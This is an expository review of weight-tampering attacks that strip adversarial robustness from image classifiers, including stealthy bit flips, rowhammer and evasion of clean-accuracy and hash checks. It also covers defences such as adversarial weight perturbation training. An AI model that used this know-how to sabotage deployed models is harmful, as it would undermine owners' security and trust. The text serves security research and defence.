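Yu and colleagues tested an attack that makes the network misclassify unmodified images of one class while keeping both clean and robust accuracy on the other nine. At the 10% budget, VGG-19 and ResNet-56 each classified 1% of the target class correctly. On the other nine classes, VGG-19 scored 80% clean and 45% robust accuracy, and ResNet-56 scored 80% and 46%.

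At a 2% budget, VGG-19's accuracy on the target class had already fallen to 11%, while ResNet-56's was still 52%. Yu and colleagues conclude that this attack is much easier than removing robustness across all classes. It is also easier to detect. If the ten classes are equally common, losing all accuracy on one of them lowers VGG-19's overall accuracy from 80% to about 72%, and a breakdown by class would show where the errors are. Yu and colleagues also define a subtler version that removes only the target class's robustness, but they give no results for it.

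Other weight attacks have similarly narrow aims. In *Optimized Parameter Search Approach for Weight Modification Attack Targeting Deep Learning Models*, Etxeberria Barrio reduced accuracy on a chosen cluster of images from 100% to between 0% and 2.7%, while the network still classified the remaining data well. *Targeted Attack Against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* describes an attack that changes the network's answer for one chosen, unmodified input while largely preserving accuracy on others. Both attacks cause errors on unaltered images, whereas adversarial parameters do harm only when someone later supplies an adversarial example.

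Yu and colleagues' attack on single images needs the smallest budget. They took 100 test images that each network classified correctly and for which ten steps of PGD found no adversarial example. They then searched for a separate set of altered weights for each image. At a 2% budget, both networks still classified all 100 images correctly, but none was still robust.

A 2% budget is therefore not safe for a network whose owner worries about one particular input. This experiment does not show whether the attack would go unnoticed. The search used only the one image and did nothing to preserve the network's accuracy on others, which Yu and colleagues do not report.

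### Flipping a few bits

Ghavami, Movi and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping*, had a similar aim but changed very few weights, some probably by a lot. Their networks store each weight in 8 bits, and flipping the highest bit changes a weight by half its full range.

The search uses gradients to estimate how flipping each bit would change the loss on clean images and a measure of robustness. It considers only flips that should lower both. In each round it ranks the candidates within every layer, picks the most damaging ones across the network and flips them. It stops when robustness is low enough or clean accuracy has fallen too far.

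Ghavami and colleagues tested the attack in simulation on four small networks trained with TRADES:

| Network | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy | Robustness measure | Same measure without TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-3, MNIST | 30 | 99.1% → 98.4% | 0.591 → 0.237 | 0.154 |
| FCN-2, MNIST | 49 | 89.4% → 89.0% | 0.716 → 0.194 | 0.081 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 71 | 79.8% → 78.9% | 0.504 → 0.201 | 0.163 |
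| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 101 | 72.6% → 72.0% | 0.683 → 0.196 | 0.096 |

No network lost a full percentage point of clean accuracy, but the robustness measure fell by 60% to 73%. For LeNet-3, 30 bit flips changed about 0.006% of the stored bits.

The robustness measure is hard to interpret. The printed formula divides the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest classes by the Euclidean length of the image vector. Halving every logit would usually shrink that gap without making any image easier to misclassify. The reported values don't fit the formula either. A probability gap can't exceed 1, and a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values around 0.5 has a length of about 28, so the measure should be below 0.04, not the reported 0.683. Ghavami and colleagues may have measured something else, such as the relative size of the change needed to fool the network.

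They do not report robust accuracy, so their 60–73% can't be compared with Yu and colleagues' results. In the example images they show, a visibly smaller change is enough to make the attacked LeNet-5 make a mistake. These examples suggest that the attack lowers robustness, but there are too few to show how common the effect is.

### Would a file hash stop the attack?

Someone who can rewrite a network's weights could simply break the network or replace it. But sabotage that lowers clean accuracy is easy to discover, so an attacker has a reason to be subtler. Adversarial parameters are one subtle option, and the attack on one chosen input is another. With adversarial parameters, the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance which inputs to target, because once robustness is gone, standard methods such as PGD can find a harmful change for almost any image. However, someone must still get the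 altered image to the network.

The other half of the objection is that a file hash would reveal the tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and with a sound hash function, changing even one bit gives a different hash. The attack therefore fails if the owner has a trustworthy hash of the original and checks the file in use against it.

This defence depends on having a trustworthy reference. Ghavami and colleagues point out that developers often start from pre-trained networks released by third parties. If the supplier altered the weights before publishing the hash, the altered file will match it. A developer who then measures only clean accuracy would not notice the change to the ResNet-56, because the altered network has higher clean accuracy than the original.

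The weights can also change after the check. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* lists cloud storage, automated release pipelines, containerized services and edge devices among the places that expose weights to tampering. Ghavami and colleagues assume an attacker who uses rowhammer, a technique that accesses rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The file on disk and its hash would stay the same. Hashing the weights again in memory would catch the change, but only if the operator does it while the network is running. Ghavami and colleagues simulated the flips rather than carrying out the physical attack.

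When no trusted reference exists, the attacker has little reason to keep the weight changes small. Instead of searching for small changes that remove robustness, a dishonest supplier could deliver an ordinarily trained network of the same design, with good clean accuracy and almost no robustness. Small changes help mainly when the user has the original weights but expects the delivered copy to differ somewhat, for example because a contractor has compressed or retrained it. The hashes would then differ for a legitimate reason, and a rough comparison of the weights might accept a change of a few percent. If the user can repeat the compression or retraining exactly, they can compare the result with the delivered copy and detect even small tampering.

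A buyer without a reference copy can still test the network by attacking it. Under PGD, the original ResNet-56 should classify about 49 of 100 test images correctly, and the altered version about one. The general attack on the weights therefore works only against people who check clean accuracy but trust the reported robustness score. Tampering aimed at a single image would be much harder to find this way, because robust accuracy on the other images might barely change.

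## Why do such weight changes exist?

Some weight changes preserve a network's response to ordinary images and affect only its response to small alterations that ordinary images don't contain. This holds exactly for a linear classifier. Yu and colleagues prove that such changes also exist in networks with hidden layers, but under assumptions that real networks may not meet.

### A classifier with 101 inputs

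A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the sum, $w \cdot x$. Suppose an attacker may change each input value by at most $\epsilon$. The most harmful choice moves every value by the full $\epsilon$, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, which shifts the sum by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. The answer flips once this shift exceeds $|w \cdot x|$, so the robust radius, the largest limit that the classifier can withstand on $x$, is

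$$r(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

Suppose there are 101 inputs, with $x = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$ and $w = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$. The weighted sum is 1 and the weights add up to 1, so the radius is 1. Changing the other 100 weights to 0.1 leaves the weighted sum at 1, because on $x$ they multiply zeros, but the weights now add up to 11 and the radius falls to 1/11. An attacker who lowers every input value by 0.1 gets 0.9 from the first weight and −0.01 from each of the others, so the total is −0.1 and the answer flips.

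The more inputs there are, the less each weight has to move. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so raising the 3,071 spare weights from 0 to about 0.01 would cut the radius from 1 to 8/255. An attacker could also concentrate the change in one weight. In the 101-input example, setting a single spare weight to 10 also gives a radius of 1/11. In the later conference version of their paper, Yu and colleagues claim to prove that such weight changes exist both when there is a limit on how far each weight moves and when there is a limit on how many weights change.

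A relative budget would rule out all of these changes, because a weight of zero has to stay at zero. Even if no weight is zero, a 10% budget lets the sum of the absolute weights grow by at most 10%. If $w \cdot x$ stays the same, the radius of a linear classifier can shrink by no more than a tenth. The linear example therefore can't explain why ResNet-56 lost nearly all its robustness under a 10% budget.

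A hidden layer removes this protection. Suppose two active hidden units both receive a spare input with weight 1, and the output layer adds one unit and subtracts the other. The two contributions cancel, so the spare input has no effect. If one incoming weight rises by 10% and the other falls by 10%, the spare input has an effective weight of 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. If a trained network ignores some alterations because large contributions cancel, small relative changes to the weights can disrupt that cancellation.

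Adversarial training keeps spare weights small in a linear classifier because the strongest attack shifts the output by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, and training reduces that shift. But if something later raises those weights, measuring clean accuracy will not detect the change.

### Tilting the boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016) proposed a geometric version of this idea before the attack on weights, in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They describe the data as a thin sheet inside the much larger space of possible images. A decision boundary has to cross the sheet in the right place to separate the classes, but it can cross at any angle. If it tilts far enough toward the sheet, it lies close to the data almost everywhere.

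Tanay and Griffin offered this as an alternative to the explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues that, in high dimensions, many tiny input changes add up to a large change in the output. They objected that $w \cdot x$ normally grows with the number of inputs too, so the ratio of the output change to $w \cdot x$ stays the same. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier looked no smaller. Their objection doesn't affect the 101-input example, because the extra weights there add to the attacker's total but contribute nothing to $w \cdot x$.

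Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, used tilting to attack trained networks. They started with a linear classifier that distinguishes threes from sevens in MNIST and changed its weights by adding a multiple of the direction in which the training images vary least. As the multiple grew to 100, the error rate stayed at 2.0%, but smaller and smaller changes to an image were enough to make the classifier misclassify a three as a seven.

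Tanay and colleagues then attacked a four-layer fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They made the first layer respond strongly to 32 directions in which the training images barely vary. Test accuracy was 92.0% before and after, but the median Euclidean length of the image alteration needed to fool the network fell from 1.5 to 0.067. This is good evidence that the mechanism works outside toy examples, but they put no limit on the weight change and had not trained the network adversarially.

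### One hidden layer

Yu and colleagues add the limit. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a network with $n$ inputs and one layer of $n_1$ hidden ReLU units, which classifies an image $x_0$ correctly. Each weight may move by at most $\gamma$, an absolute budget. The construction has four steps:

1. Choose a direction $v$ orthogonal to the image, so that $v \cdot x_0 = 0$, with nearly every entry equal to 1 or −1. To find one, split the pixels into two groups of almost equal total brightness, give one group +1 and the other −1, and adjust a single entry to make the balance exact.
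2. Pick a wrong class. For each hidden unit that favours the wrong class over the right one, add $\gamma v$ to its incoming weights. For every other unit, subtract $\gamma v$.
3. On $x_0$ the added weights contribute $\gamma\, v \cdot x_0 = 0$. Every hidden unit receives the same total as before, and the logits don't change.
4. On the altered image $x_0 + \epsilon v$, the added weights line up with the added pixel values. Every hidden unit's total moves by at least $\epsilon\gamma(n-1)$, always in the direction that helps the wrong class.

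For a CIFAR-10 image with $\epsilon = 8/255$, moving each weight by only 0.001 shifts every unit's total by about 0.096. The shifts then add up across the hidden layer. They are enough to flip the answer if the layer is wide enough:

$$n_1 > \frac{2A}{\min\{\epsilon\gamma(n-1),\, b\}\; c\, \eta}$$

The remaining symbols describe the trained network:

- $A$ is an upper limit on the gap between any two logits for images close to $x_0$.
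- $\eta$ is a share of the hidden units, all of which have outputs above $b$ on $x_0$. A unit with a small output can fall only as far as zero, so the proof counts only these.
- $c$ is a lower limit on how differently a hidden unit's outgoing weights treat any two classes.

If $A = 10$, $b = c = 0.1$ and half of the units are active, the layer needs about 4,150 units.

The formula may not show that every sufficiently wide network is vulnerable, because $c$ has to hold for every hidden unit. The more units there are, the smaller the smallest difference between outgoing weights is likely to be. If those weights look random, $c$ shrinks roughly as fast as $n_1$ grows, and widening the layer may never satisfy the condition. Yu and colleagues argue that trained weights can be treated as random, so that a suitable $c$ exists, but they don't consider how $c$ changes with width. The proof can probably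 be repaired by using a condition on the average difference across active units instead, since it adds up the contributions of all of them.

### From one image to the whole test set

A weight change built for one image may alter the network's answers on others. Theorem 4.2 keeps accuracy the same on all normal images, but it requires $m$ directions orthogonal to every normal image, one for each class. The attacker adds a mixture of these directions to the first layer. Because of the orthogonality, every logit on every normal image stays exactly the same. To attack an image of a given class, the attacker then moves the image along that class's direction.

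The theorem guarantees adversarial examples for at least half of the images. The bound is half because, for each image, moving along $v$ or along $-v$ leaves enough ReLU units active, but the direction that works differs between images. The attacker therefore chooses the direction that works for more of them.

The theorem does not guarantee any loss of robustness for VGG-19 and ResNet-56, because both already misclassified more than half of the test images under PGD before their weights were changed. For a network with 70% robust accuracy, it would guarantee a drop of at least 20 percentage points.

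The required width also rises steeply, because $\epsilon\gamma(n-1)$ in the earlier condition becomes $\epsilon\gamma/m$. With the same illustrative numbers and ten classes, the layer would need about 127 million hidden units instead of 4,150. Much of this increase arises because the proof scales each direction to a total length of 1. A direction spread over thousands of pixels then has tiny entries, and the attack uses only a small part of its budget. A more careful proof might show that far fewer units are enough.

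### Do real images leave a direction unused?

Yu and colleagues require the set of normal images to have a dimension lower than $n - m$. The proof depends on the stronger condition that the images' linear span (everything that adding and scaling them can produce) leaves at least $m$ directions free.

A set can have a low dimension and still span the whole space. Consider pictures of a single white pixel on a black background. Two numbers, the pixel's row and column, are enough to describe each picture. But every pixel is lit in one of the pictures, so a direction orthogonal to all of them would have to be zero at every pixel. Natural photographs may well depend on far fewer numbers than they have pixels, but this doesn't show that any nonzero direction is orthogonal to all of them.

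Yu and colleagues write that MNIST and CIFAR-10 clearly satisfy the condition. This is plausible for MNIST, because the digits sit in the middle of the image and, as Tanay and colleagues note, pixels near the edge are never active. Each of these pixels provides a free direction. Alterations to these pixels are easy to defend against, though, because blanking the border before classification removes them.

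It is much more doubtful whether CIFAR-10 has any direction in which its images never vary. Tanay and colleagues say that standard datasets other than MNIST don't normally have pixels that are never active. Combinations of pixels could still cancel in every image, but 50,000 training photographs are enough to span 3,072 dimensions, and fine texture and camera noise probably give every direction at least a little variation. Computing the rank of the matrix of training images would settle the question for the training set, but Yu and colleagues don't report it.

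If the condition fails for CIFAR-10, the theorem doesn't apply, but similar weight changes may still exist. Clean accuracy depends only on which class has the highest logit. A weight change that uses a direction in which clean images vary slightly will shift their logits slightly, and most predictions will stay the same. The SVHN experiment relied on such directions and lost no measurable accuracy. The attacker needs the permitted alteration to be large compared with the natural variation in that direction, which is a much weaker requirement than no variation.

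The theorems also assume a fully connected first layer, where every unit has its own weight for every pixel. VGG-19 and ResNet-56 are convolutional and apply the same small filters across the image, so an attacker can't give their first layers an arbitrary pattern that spans the whole image.

### Many layers

Another pair of theorems uses depth instead of width. The network has $L$ hidden layers of equal width and no biases. For a single image, the attacker changes each layer's weights in directions orthogonal to the signal that enters that layer. The signals in every layer then stay the same for that image, but the network's gradient changes.

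Here Yu and colleagues measure robustness as the squared gap between two logits divided by the squared length of the gap's gradient, taking the lowest value over the wrong classes. This is the square of a distance estimate like the one in their experiments. The gap is fixed, so a longer gradient means lower robustness. The attacker can add or subtract each layer's change. Averaged over all combinations of signs, the cross terms between layers cancel, which leaves the original squared gradient plus a positive contribution from every layer. At least one combination does as well as the average, so

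$$R_{\text{new}} \le \frac{R_{\text{old}}}{1 + G/4B}$$

where $B$ is an upper limit on the squared gradient of any logit and $G$ is the sum of the layers' contributions. If each layer contributes 1% of $4B$, a network with 100 layers loses half of $R$, which means 29% of the estimated distance. With enough layers, $R$ can go as low as the attacker likes.

This assumes that $B$ and the contribution per layer stay the same as the network gets deeper, which training doesn't guarantee. One condition, as printed, also requires a nonzero gradient for every unit in every layer. An inactive ReLU unit has a gradient of zero, so a single one violates the condition. The proof appears to need much less, roughly one active and influential unit per layer.

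More fundamentally, a large gradient does not prove that an adversarial example exists. The gradient describes the network only very close to the image, and a ReLU network's response can change direction after a tiny step. The distance estimate and PGD gave very different results in the weight-swapping experiment on ResNet-56.

The version for a whole distribution requires the signals in every layer, across all normal images, to stay within a low-dimensional subspace. It also divides the average squared gap by the average squared gradient, instead of averaging the ratio image by image, so a few images can dominate the measure. If the squared gradient became 1,000 times larger on 1% of images and stayed the same on the rest, the measure would fall to about one-eleventh of its value, even though 99% of the images were as robust as before. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove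 the result for the average distance.

### Deeper and wider networks in practice

Yu and colleagues tested the effects of depth and width by training larger versions of VGG-19 and repeating their search for adversarial parameters. The adversarial rate is 1 for an attack that removes all robustness without reducing clean accuracy.

| Network | Clean / robust, before | Clean / robust, 4% budget | Rate, 2% budget | Rate, 4% budget |
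|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 80% / 45% | 77% / 30% | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 8 more layers | 80% / 47% | 78% / 32% | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 16 more layers | 78% / 44% | 75% / 27% | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 24 more layers | 79% / 43% | 73% / 20% | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 32 more layers | 76% / 44% | 71% / 19% | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 1.25 times as wide | 80% / 42% | 76% / 29% | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 times as wide | 81% / 41% | 77% / 30% | 0.12 | 0.26 |
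| 2 times as wide | 78% / 44% | 74% / 31% | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 2.5 times as wide | 80% / 44% | 76% / 30% | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Greater depth made the attack easier. Eight extra layers made little difference at the 4% budget, but 32 raised the rate from 0.32 to 0.53. Width had no clear effect, though all four wider networks had slightly lower rates than the original at the same budget. Results were similar with the distance estimate, where the rate at 4% rose from 0.36 to 0.48 for the deepest network and stayed between 0.25 and 0.35 for the wider ones.

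The depth result is in the direction the theory predicts, and Yu and colleagues regard it as validation. But the deeper networks also lost more clean accuracy, 5 or 6 points for the two deepest compared with 3 for the original, whereas the theorem describes changes that don't reduce clean accuracy. Perhaps deeper networks simply amplify any disturbance to their weights. Applying random changes to the deeper networks would help separate the two explanations, but they report random changes only for the original VGG-19 and for ResNet-56.

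They suggest that width made little difference because wide layers contain a lot of redundancy. The result doesn't contradict the width theorems, which give a width sufficient for an attack to exist but don't imply that each added unit makes the attack easier. The theorems also concern a single hidden layer under an absolute budget, while the experiments used a deep convolutional network under a relative budget. A more direct test would check whether the weight changes found by the search act mostly along directions in which clean signals barely vary.

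### The smallest change that alters an output

The existence theorems show that some small change works, but not how small it can be. Evans and Tanner (2026) study a related problem in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*. They derive an exact formula for the smallest change to a single layer that makes the network produce specified logits on a fixed set of inputs.

Let $z$ be the signal entering the layer for one input. Working backwards from the target logits through the later layers gives the change $m$ that the layer's output needs. The smallest weight change that turns $z$ into the required output is

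$$\Delta W^* = \frac{m\, z^{\top}}{\|z\|_2^2}, \qquad \text{with size}\quad \|\Delta W^*\|_F = \frac{\|m\|_2}{\|z\|_2}$$

The size of a weight change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual weights. If $z$ has length 10 and the output has to move by 2, the smallest weight change that works has size 2/10 = 0.2. For several inputs, the signals are the columns of a matrix $Z$, the required output changes are the columns of $M$, and the formula is $\Delta W^* = M Z^{\dagger}$. Multiplying by the pseudoinverse $Z^{\dagger}$ is the equivalent of dividing by $Z$ when $Z$ has no ordinary inverse.

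The formula recovers the linear example. Suppose the output on $x$ must stay at 1 but fall to 0 when every input value drops by 1/11. The smallest weight change that achieves both leaves the first weight alone and adds 0.1 to each of the other 100. Its size is 1, the same as for a change that brings the output on $x$ itself to zero. Halving the robust radius takes a change of size only 0.1, which adds 0.01 to each of those 100 weights. In this example, a weight change too small to cause an error on the clean input can still remove much of the robustness at that input.

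Evans and Tanner checked the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. The calculated minimum weight change ranged from 0.421 for the first layer to 0.104 for the fourth. They then trained one layer at a time to change the answer on one point, with a penalty on large weight changes. Every successful attempt used a change larger than the calculated minimum. The closest were 0.110 for the fourth layer and 0.112 for the fifth, whose minimum was 0.105. The minimum applies only to the target logits they chose, so another target could in principle flip the class with a smaller change, but they found none.

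Working backwards from the logits requires the later layers to be invertible near the input. The test network used LeakyReLU, which can be inverted because it shrinks negative signals instead of setting them to zero. With ordinary ReLU or pooling, the method may give only an upper bound on the smallest change.

The worst-case bound from Tsai and colleagues multiplies the largest possible amplification in each later layer. Such bounds show that weight changes below some size can't alter the network's answer, but they may greatly understate how large a change the network can take. The exact formula instead uses the signal that a given input actually produces, and it gives a weight change that does alter the output. Evans and Tanner describe the earlier bounds as far less precise for this reason.

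They also derive a looser bound that allows changes in every layer. The prediction can change only if the gap between the top two logits is at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\Delta w\|_2$, where $L$ limits how fast the logits can change with the weights. For one image and a ResNet18, the gap was 2.55 and they estimated $L$ at about 564, so no weight change with a norm below about 0.0032 should flip the prediction. When they pruned the network, the prediction flipped only at a norm of 0.0914, nearly 29 times larger. Part of this difference arises because pruning isn't designed to move the weights in the most harmful direction, not because the bound is loose.

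Neither result directly gives the smallest weight change that lowers robust accuracy. In the linear example, the most harmful alteration of the input is easy to work out, so the formula can assume it. In a deep network, that alteration depends on the weights, which the attacker is changing. Finding the smallest weight change would mean searching over weights and input alterations together, for many images, while keeping the network's answers on unaltered images correct. Yu and colleagues' search attempts something close to this, so the budgets at which it succeeds are upper limits on the weight change an attacker needs.

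## Does training against weight changes help?

Developers can search for harmful weight changes during training as well as after it. They find the small weight change that raises the robust loss most, then update the network so that this change does less harm. Dongxian Wu, Shu-Tao Xia and Yisen Wang did this in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), and their networks resisted attacks on new images better than networks from ordinary adversarial training. But they measured that gain without altering the finished weights. There is less evidence on whether such networks stay robust when their weights change, and some of it is discouraging.

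### Robust overfitting

Wu and colleagues wanted to reduce robust overfitting, not to stop tampering. In robust overfitting, a network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images during long adversarial training, but its resistance on test images peaks and then declines. The team trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. Under PGD attack, the final network correctly classified 84% of the training images but only 43% of the test images. The team writes that the gap between training and test accuracy in ordinary training is always below 10 percentage points.

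Robustness on test images peaked at epoch 103, just after the first cut in the learning rate. A developer can therefore stop early and keep the weights from the best epoch. But at around epoch 100 the network withstands attacks on only about 60% of the training images, so early stopping gives up much of what the network could learn from further training.

Flatness may explain the gap. The robust loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each position is a different set of weights. Training finds a low point for the training images, but the landscape for test images, though similar in shape, has its low points in slightly different places. This mismatch raises the test loss only slightly if the network sits on a broad, flat floor, but can raise it much more in a narrow valley. The mismatch has the same effect as a small weight change, so training against weight changes might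 reduce overfitting.

Wu and colleagues moved the trained weights along random directions and plotted the loss on adversarial examples. The curves were flat before epoch 103 and steeper afterwards. Wu and colleagues also tested four alternatives to plain adversarial training: TRADES, early stopping, a method that emphasises misclassified images, and one that adds unlabelled images. All four had flatter curves and smaller gaps between training and test robustness than plain adversarial training.

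However, a small gap is not enough for good test robustness. A network that gave every image the same answer would be useless despite having almost no gap. Early stopping gave the flattest curve and the smallest gap, but not the highest robustness on test images.

### How adversarial weight perturbation works

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) adds a second attacker to the training formula. The first attacker alters the images, and the second alters the weights:

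$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\nu}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i;\, w+\nu), \qquad \|\nu^{(l)}\| \le \gamma\,\|w^{(l)}\| \ \text{ for every layer } l$$

Each image has its own alteration $\delta_i$, but all the images share one weight change $\nu$, so the weight attacker must find a change that does harm across the whole batch. The budget for each layer's change is proportional to the length of its weight vector. With $\gamma = 0.005$, a layer whose weight vector has length 20 can move by at most 0.1.

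For each batch of training images, the method takes four steps:

1. Run ten steps of PGD on the images, using the current weights.
2. Compute how the average loss on the altered images depends on the weights. Move each layer's weights in the direction that raises the loss, up to the budget.
3. At these perturbed weights, compute an ordinary training update that lowers the loss on the altered images.
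4. Apply the update, then subtract the perturbation.

Suppose a weight is 0.500 and the perturbation raises it to 0.502. If the update computed there is −0.010, the weight falls to 0.492, and subtracting the perturbation leaves 0.490. The network keeps the lesson learned at the perturbed weights without keeping the perturbation. In symbols, the whole procedure reduces to

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(w+\nu)$$

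where $\eta$ is the learning rate. It adds about 8% to the training time. Taking five or ten steps to find the weight change, instead of one, made almost no difference to robustness on test images.

The budget for weight changes, $\gamma$, has to be small. Values from 0.001 to 0.005 worked well for both plain adversarial training and TRADES. At 0.02 the loss landscape was flattest, but robustness fell on both training and test images.

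Random weight changes take less compute than adversarial ones, but they do not work as a substitute. They flattened the loss landscape only when $\gamma$ reached about 0.6, and changes that large made the network hard to train. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, give a mathematical reason. For a small change of fixed length, the loss rises most if the change points along the gradient. In a network with $k$ weights, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient and has on average only about $\sqrt{2/(\pi k)}$ of the maximum effect. For 10 million weights, that is about 0.025%.

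Their experiments show a similarly large difference between random weight changes and changes along the gradient. An ordinarily trained ResNet-34 classified 72.5% of images correctly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Random changes of 0.001 to each weight moved its accuracy by no more than 0.1 points, while changes of the same size along the gradient cut it to 22.2%.

### What AWP gained

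Wu and colleagues compared plain adversarial training with AWP on three datasets. They report robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD for the best and last epochs.

| Dataset | Training | Robust, best epoch | Robust, last epoch | Clean, best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | plain | 53.4% | 44.5% | 92.2% |
| SVHN | AWP | 59.1% | 55.9% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | plain | 52.8% | 44.4% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | AWP | 55.4% | 54.7% | 82.0% |
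| CIFAR-100 | plain | 27.2% | 20.8% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | AWP | 30.7% | 30.3% | 54.2% |

On CIFAR-10, AWP raised robust accuracy by 10.3 points at the last epoch but only 2.6 points at the best epoch. Most of the last-epoch gain came from preventing the late decline, which early stopping also avoids. AWP lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it on SVHN.

The gains don't seem to come from gradient masking, because robust accuracy also improved under AutoAttack. On larger CIFAR-10 networks, AWP raised robust accuracy from 52.6% to 54.0% for plain adversarial training and from 53.1% to 56.2% for TRADES. The smallest gain, from 59.5% to 60.1%, was for the method that uses extra unlabelled images, perhaps because those images already provided much of the same benefit.

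Stutz and colleagues (2021) trained their own AWP network and found a smaller advantage over early stopping. Under AutoAttack, plain adversarial training reached 37.2% robust accuracy without early stopping and 45.4% with it. AWP reached 45.7% without early stopping and 46.4% with it. They tested only 1,000 images, so the one-point difference between the two early-stopped networks could easily be chance.

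Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification, based on a PAC-Bayes bound. Bounds of this kind limit a network's average error on new data when random noise $u$ disturbs its weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\text{robust error on new images at } w+u\big] \;\le\; \rho(w) + \Big(\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)] - \rho(w)\Big) + \text{complexity term}$$

Here $\rho$ is the robust error on the training images. The middle term is the average harm from the noise, and AWP reduces the worst-case harm, which is at least as large. The left side includes noise in the weights, so a useful version of this bound would give some information about how much robustness remains after random weight changes.

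The bound is useless at realistic budgets. For a network with 11 million weights trained on 50,000 images, with noise whose total length is 0.5% of the weight vector's, the complexity term as printed comes to about 10. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing about the trained networks, though it explains why flatness might help.

### Why old adversarial examples give the wrong answer

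The classifier with 101 inputs shows how much a test can miss if it reuses old adversarial examples. With the original weights, only the first input affects the output. If an attacker may change each input by 0.1, the best attack lowers the first input to 0.9, and changing the others has no effect.

After the 100 spare weights change to 0.1, the output on this old example is still 0.9, so the classifier looks as robust as before. But a new attack that lowers all 101 inputs flips the answer.

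In general, if $\delta_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the worst alteration for the original weights, then

$$L(x+\delta_{\mathrm{old}},\, y;\, w+\nu) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, w+\nu)$$

The left side is the loss a test measures if it reuses old adversarial examples, and the right side is the robust loss of the altered network. Wu and colleagues attribute two earlier studies' failure to find a link between flatness and robust overfitting to their reuse of old examples. PGD only approximates the maximum on the right, so it makes sense to try the old examples as well as new ones and keep whichever gives the higher loss.

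By default, AWP makes the adversarial images with the original weights and reuses them after perturbing the weights. Repeating the search for images and weights two or three times improved robustness only slightly and took much longer. Reusing the images is reasonable in training, where they only have to provide a useful update, but in a test it would make the altered network look more robust than it is.

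### Measuring flatness

Plots of the loss can mislead. Stutz and colleagues found that using smaller training batches and switching to the Adam optimizer both improved robustness but made the landscape look less flat. They therefore measured flatness using the average and worst-case rises in robust loss introduced earlier, where a smaller rise means a flatter landscape.

For the average case, they applied ten random weight changes of up to 50% of each layer's length and attacked each altered network with 20 steps of PGD. For the worst case, they searched for harmful images and weights together, using 20 steps and ten restarts. They state a worst-case budget of 0.075% of each layer's length, although one passage in the supplement implies 0.3%.

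The worst-case search may choose new weights for each batch of 128 images, so the measured harm is likely greater than a single tampered file could cause at the same budget.

Rescaling the weights without changing the network's function does not affect either measure. In the ResNet-18, batch normalization follows every convolutional layer and cancels any change in the overall size of that layer's weights. Doubling the weights also doubles the perturbation budget, so the perturbed networks compute the same functions as before.

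The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian lacks this property. Halving the weights squeezes the same landscape into half the distance, which makes its curvature about four times as large. Doubling them has the opposite effect. The eigenvalue therefore varied widely among the rescaled copies described earlier, while the average-case measure stayed between 1.21 and 1.36 and the worst-case measure between 6.48 and 6.50.

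The measures still depend on how confident the network is. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by a constant above 1 leaves every answer the same but scales up the logits, so mistakes add more to the loss, which may then rise faster when the weights change. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give less confident answers, suggests this effect could be large. It cut the average-case measure from 1.21 to 0.65, while robust accuracy rose by only 1.6 points.

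Here are ten of the networks that Stutz and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10, all without early stopping:

| Training | Robust accuracy | Average rise in robust loss | Worst-case rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment (heavy image distortions) | 46.0% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| AWP | 45.7% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Label noise (some labels random) | 43.8% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
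| Weight clipping (all weights kept small) | 43.5% | 0.41 | 4.57 |
| TRADES | 43.3% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD (optimizer that seeks flat regions) | 41.4% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Weight averaging | 40.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| Label smoothing | 38.8% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Plain adversarial training | 37.2% | 1.21 | 6.48 |

More robust networks tended to be flatter. Across all the networks in the study, the robust loss had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case flatness but only 0.54 with worst-case flatness. Confidence may explain part of the stronger correlation, because very confident mistakes raise both the robust loss and its sensitivity to weight changes.

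Flatness measured on unaltered images was a poor guide to the robust loss, with a correlation of only 0.27 in the average case. A developer who perturbs the weights and checks only the loss on unaltered images would therefore learn little about robustness.

### Is the AWP network flat in the worst direction?

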